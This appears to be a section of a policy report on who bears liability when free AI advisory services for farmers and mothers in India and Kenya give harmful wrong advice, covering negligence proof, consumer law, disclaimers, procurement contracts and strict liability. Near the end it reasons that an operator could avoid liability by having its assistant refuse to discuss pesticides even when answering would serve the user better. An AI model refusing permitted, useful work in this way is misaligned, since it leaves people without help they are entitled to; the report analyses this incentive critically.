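Wrong advice can also harm people the operator doesn't know about. Nearly eight in ten of the Kenyan farmers had passed on FarmerChat's advice in the previous month, and about a third of those had shared it with more than ten people. If a recommended dose is wrong, the operator can phone the farmer who asked, but it has no phone numbers for her neighbours. It should ask her whom she told and send her a short recorded correction to play to them.

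## Who is answerable when the advice is wrong?

When a service finds that its advice has caused harm, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose a wheat farmer in Bihar calls a free, government-backed AI service and asks how much weedkiller to mix. The service tells her to use ten times the dose on the label, which she cannot read. She sprays her field and loses wheat worth 40,000 rupees.

The case is invented, but any phone in India can reach Bharat-VISTAAR's AI on 155261, according to Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India*. The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture* reports that it is unclear who would be accountable if farmers lost money by following that service's advice. The farmer could try several people and organisations:

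| Whom she could ask to pay | Her argument | Their likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model wrote the wrong number | It sold a general model and did not choose to use it for pesticide doses |
| Organisation running the service | It chose the documents and let the system give doses | The advice was free, and the label had the right dose |
| Ministry | It launched the service and told farmers to call | A contractor built and ran it |
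| Funder | It paid for the service | It never dealt with her or approved any answer |
| Pesticide maker or dealer | The product killed her wheat | She used ten times the dose on the label |
| Frontline worker, if one passed on the answer | She trusted the worker | An employer told the worker to use the service |

If nobody else pays, the user bears the whole loss, although she could do the least to prevent it. The organisation running the service has the weakest excuse, because it could have made the system read out approved doses word for word.

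In practice these roles overlap. The World Bank reports that a partnership facility it runs with South Korea gave MahaVISTAAR, Maharashtra's farm assistant, access to specialists to fine-tune its core algorithm. A funder that helps in this way is harder to describe as uninvolved. IDR reports that state health authorities reviewed ARMMAN's two maternal-health chatbots before launch. Those authorities therefore share some responsibility for the decision to use the chatbots. ARMMAN's Amrita Mahale told IDR that accountability "remains an evolving area".

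Making frontline workers pay for wrong advice would probably backfire. ASHABot's nurse-midwives already avoided answering for fear of exposing their ignorance, and a worker who could lose a month's wages for passing on a wrong answer would have more reason to stay silent.

### What the farmer would have to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, she would need to show roughly four things:

1. The service gave her that dose. Without a recording, it is her word against the operator's.
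2. She mixed that amount. A neighbour who watched could confirm it.
3. The dose killed the wheat, and not drought or disease. A farm officer would need to see the field soon afterwards.
4. The operator was careless. The best evidence is its own test results and error reports, which she does not have.

A recording should include her question as well as the answer, in case the service misheard her.

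It is unclear whether Bharat-VISTAAR keeps recordings that a caller could get. The *Privacy Policy* of Kisan Sarathi, the government service that connects farmers to human scientists, gives some idea of what a caller might find. It lists recordings, call logs and transcripts among the data collected and allows disclosure to courts, but sets no fixed period for keeping them. It gives users access to the account details they supplied, without clearly promising a copy of a recording. A farmer who deletes her account could also destroy her evidence, because the service may then permanently remove her data.

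### Why free advice may fall outside consumer law

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 offers an easier route than an ordinary court, at least on paper. The National Consumer Helpline's *Knowledge Base Details*, a government guide, says that people have two years to complain to a district commission. They don't need a lawyer, and they pay no fee if the goods or services cost 500,000 rupees or less. The complaint must be in writing, but an agent or a consumer association can file it for someone who cannot write.

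The main obstacle is price. The definitions in LawX's *Section 2 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* count supplying "news or other information" as a service, but exclude any service that is free of charge. The farmer has two possible replies:

- The Act also protects people who benefit from a service that someone else pays for, if the payer approves. She could argue that the ministry paid a company to advise farmers like her.
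- India's Supreme Court ruled on free treatment under the previous consumer law in 1995, in *Indian Medical Association v. V.P. Shantha*. Patients at hospitals that treated everyone free had no claim, but non-paying patients did if the hospital charged others. A farm service with some paying users might fall on the better side of that line.

Her second obstacle would be that the Act excludes people who use a service for a commercial purpose. It makes an exception for people earning a living through self-employment, but the exception mentions only goods. The Act therefore clearly protects her when she buys weedkiller, but less clearly when she uses advice about it.

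The Act's product-liability rules could also help. They make anyone who provides a service "in respect of" a product liable for faulty service or for failing to give adequate warnings. Advice on a pesticide dose might qualify, if the commission accepted that a free service counts. But the harm the Act covers includes injury and property damage, not commercial or economic loss. The farmer might recover the value of the dead plants but not the profit she expected from the harvest.

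The pesticide maker is in a stronger position. It is liable if its product is defective or lacks adequate instructions, but it can defend itself by showing that the buyer misused the product. Because the label was right, the law would probably treat the AI's mistake as the buyer's.

### Rules for pesticides, health software and AI

No law in India or Kenya deals specifically with wrong advice from an AI, and there seems to be no published case of a court or regulator applying existing rules to such advice.

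| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it does | Fit with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Protection Act, India | In force since July 2020 | Gives consumers compensation for defective products and poor services | Free advice is probably outside it |
| Insecticides Act 1968 and Rules 1971, India | In force | Require registration and labelling of pesticides | Aimed at the product, not at advice |
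| Medical Devices Rules 2017, India | In force, and extended to software in 2020 | Regulate software meant for diagnosis or treatment | Depends on the purpose the maker states |
| AI Governance Guidelines, India | Published November 2025, voluntary | Recommend liability based on role, risk and care taken | Cover advisers in principle, but nobody can enforce them |
| Artificial Intelligence Bill, Kenya | Before the Senate | Would require risk assessments and records | Names health and farming as high-risk areas |

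#### Pesticides and medical software

India's government wants to replace its pesticide law. It asked for comments on a new draft in January 2026 (Press Information Bureau, *Government invites public comments on Draft Pesticides Management Bill, 2025*, 2026), and the agriculture minister was still holding consultations in September (webindia123, *Clear need for new legislation concerning seeds, pesticides*, 2026). An opinion article, South First's *Pesticide Management Bill 2025 falls short of addressing risks to farmers*, argues that the law should also cover what agricultural officers prescribe, and that someone should record and monitor all crop-protection advice. It would be natural to include AI advisers in those rules, since a farmer sprays the same dose whether an officer or an AI recommends it.

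The medical-device rules have a different gap because they depend on what the maker intends the software to do. An assistant such as MATRI, which does not diagnose or prescribe, may fall outside them even though a mother may use its answer to decide whether to take her baby to hospital.

#### India's AI guidelines

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act often shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is meant for companies that carry other people's content without changing it. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) take the view that it would not apply to many AI systems that generate content. If so, the operator of such a system could not claim that it only passed on a message, but a farmer given wrong advice would still have to prove her case.

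India's AI governance guidelines leave open how to divide liability among the companies involved. Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes their general approach, which bases liability on each company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took due care. Under this approach, the organisation running the service would usually bear more liability than the developer of a general model. The Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary frameworks lack legal force and that users often have no effective way to complain.

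#### Kenya's bill

Kenya has no dedicated AI law in force, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Article 46 of its constitution gives consumers a right to compensation for harm from defective goods or services, including those provided by public bodies. The article does not specify whether someone who uses a free service is a consumer.

The AI bill had its first reading in April 2026 and has reached the second-reading stage, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) explains that organisations using high-risk AI would have to assess its risks before launch, keep documentation and allow a qualified person to override decisions that affect safety. A new commissioner could inspect records, investigate complaints and impose fines. Deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment could bring a fine of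 up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison or both. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to take proper care would also be guilty.

The records could matter more than the fines to a Kenyan farmer whose crop has died, because the fines would not replace her harvest. Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation* reports that some analysts see gaps in how Kenya's AI bill treats liability.

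#### The World Health Organization's guidance

In January 2024 the WHO published guidance on the use in health of large multimodal models, AI models that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The guidance recommends that independent auditors examine widely used models after release. It is voluntary, but a health ministry could make parts of it binding by putting them into a law or a contract, and a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful operator would do.

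### What a disclaimer does

The *Terms of Service* (2026) of AgriVoz, a free AI farm adviser, disclaim liability for crop losses and tell users to consult a local expert before critical decisions. Crystal Crop Protection's *Disclaimer* (2026) tells users of the pesticide company's website and app to check doses with its representatives and against product labels and regulations. Both instructions are sensible for users who can read a label or reach an expert.

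A court might not enforce such terms against the farmer in Bihar. It would probably ask whether she had a fair chance to read and agree to them, and a caller who has never seen the website has a good argument that she did not. The terms would be even harder to enforce against a neighbour who heard the dose from her. The Consumer Protection Act also lets people challenge unfair contracts. Its list of unfair terms does not mention liability waivers, but is not exhaustive.

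Reading the disclaimer aloud would give her notice, but it would not help her check the dose. Small print did not prevent the loss of Wu's sesame, and users would soon stop listening to a spoken disclaimer that played before every answer. The disclaimer also conflicts with how officials promote these services. At Bharat-VISTAAR's launch, the agriculture minister told farmers to "ask and get straight answers".

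A specific warning, such as "Do not put more than 10 ml in one tank", could help both the farmer and the operator. It gives her a limit she can follow, and the operator could cite it as an adequate warning. The limit should come from the approved label, because a model that gets the dose wrong may get the warning wrong too. If the operator wants her to consult an expert, it should offer to connect her call to one.

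### What governments and funders can do without a new law

A ministry that buys or pays for an assistant can settle many of these questions in the contract:

| Tool | What it could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Make the supplier keep recordings, report dangerous answers and pay for certain losses | Proposal |
| Review before launch | Let officials or experts refuse an unsafe service | Exists for ARMMAN's chatbots |
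| Funders' test requirements | Hold back money until the assistant passes a test on doses or emergencies | Proposal |
| Stored logs | Show what the caller asked and what she heard | Exists for Kisan Sarathi's human experts |
| Public error reports | Warn other services about the same mistake | Some international records exist; India plans a national database |
| Compensation fund | Pay users without a lawsuit | Proposal |

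A good contract would require the supplier to keep the audio, the transcript, the retrieved passages and the answer for at least two years, which is how long a consumer has to complain. After any answer about pesticides, the service could text the caller a reference number. A caller who cannot read the message can still show it to someone who helps her complain.

The contract should also specify who pays the farmer. She is not a party to it, so she probably could not enforce a promise the supplier made to the ministry. It would be simpler for the ministry to pay her and recover the money from the supplier. According to India's guidelines, officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, so a standard contract would help more than leaving each state to write its own.

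Funders could set similar conditions, such as passing a private test before each new release. Pezego-HITL's automated check against Ghana's pesticide rules shows that software can do part of this work. For live services, funders could require experts to review user queries, as ARMMAN does. IDR reports that ARMMAN's experts reviewed all of the first 500 queries during the initial rollout in two states and now review 5% each month.

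Public error reports would let the operators of one service learn from another's mistakes. India's government plans a national database of AI incidents as a medium-term step. *AI Incident Reporting*, from the IIT Madras research centre CeRAI, proposes a framework that includes an authority to run such a database. The OECD's record of Wu's loss gave the wrong area for his field, so a useful database would need details from the operator's logs as well as from news reports. It would also need to accept reports by phone, because otherwise most reports would come from people who can write.

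### Should a careful operator still have to pay?

Under strict liability, the operator would pay for harm from a wrong answer even if it had been careful. The farmer would no longer have to prove carelessness, for which the operator holds most of the evidence.

Strict liability also rewards precautions that a negligence rule may not. Suppose that each year, bad advice from a service causes one in 10,000 users to lose a crop worth 40,000 rupees. The average loss is 4 rupees per user. A dose check that costs 1 rupee per user and halves these losses would save the operator 2 rupees per user in compensation under strict liability. If only one harmed farmer in ten could prove negligence, the check would save just 0.2 rupees per user, and an operator that considered only its own costs would skip it.

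The main objection to liability is that it could end free services for people who have nothing else. This seems unlikely on the figures above, since 4 rupees would add about 12% to the 33 rupees a year that FarmerChat reportedly costs per farmer. But if one user in 1,000 lost a crop, liability would come to 40 rupees per farmer and more than double the cost of the service. Even then, it might be worth keeping the service open, because its good advice might still be worth more to farmers than the losses.

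The operator of a free service has another reason to be too cautious, because it would pay for wrong answers but earn nothing from right ones. In the earlier example, which used invented values, a right answer gains the user 40, a wrong one loses her 400 and a referral gains her 10. If 5% of answers are wrong and she catches none, an answer is worth 18 to her on average, which is more than a referral, so the assistant should answer. But the operator would owe an average of 20 per answer, and could avoid this by having the assistant refuse to discuss pesticides.

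I think strict liability makes most sense for a few errors that an operator can largely prevent, such as recommending a dose above the label's maximum. For other serious losses, a public compensation fund could pay without requiring proof of carelessness. At the assumed rate of harm, covering Bharat-VISTAAR's first 300,000 farmers would cost about 1.2 million rupees a year. A farm officer would still have to inspect each field, since some crops would have died even with good advice. If the government paid for everything, operators would have less reason to prevent mistakes. Each operator should therefore pay a share that rises with the losses its advice causes.
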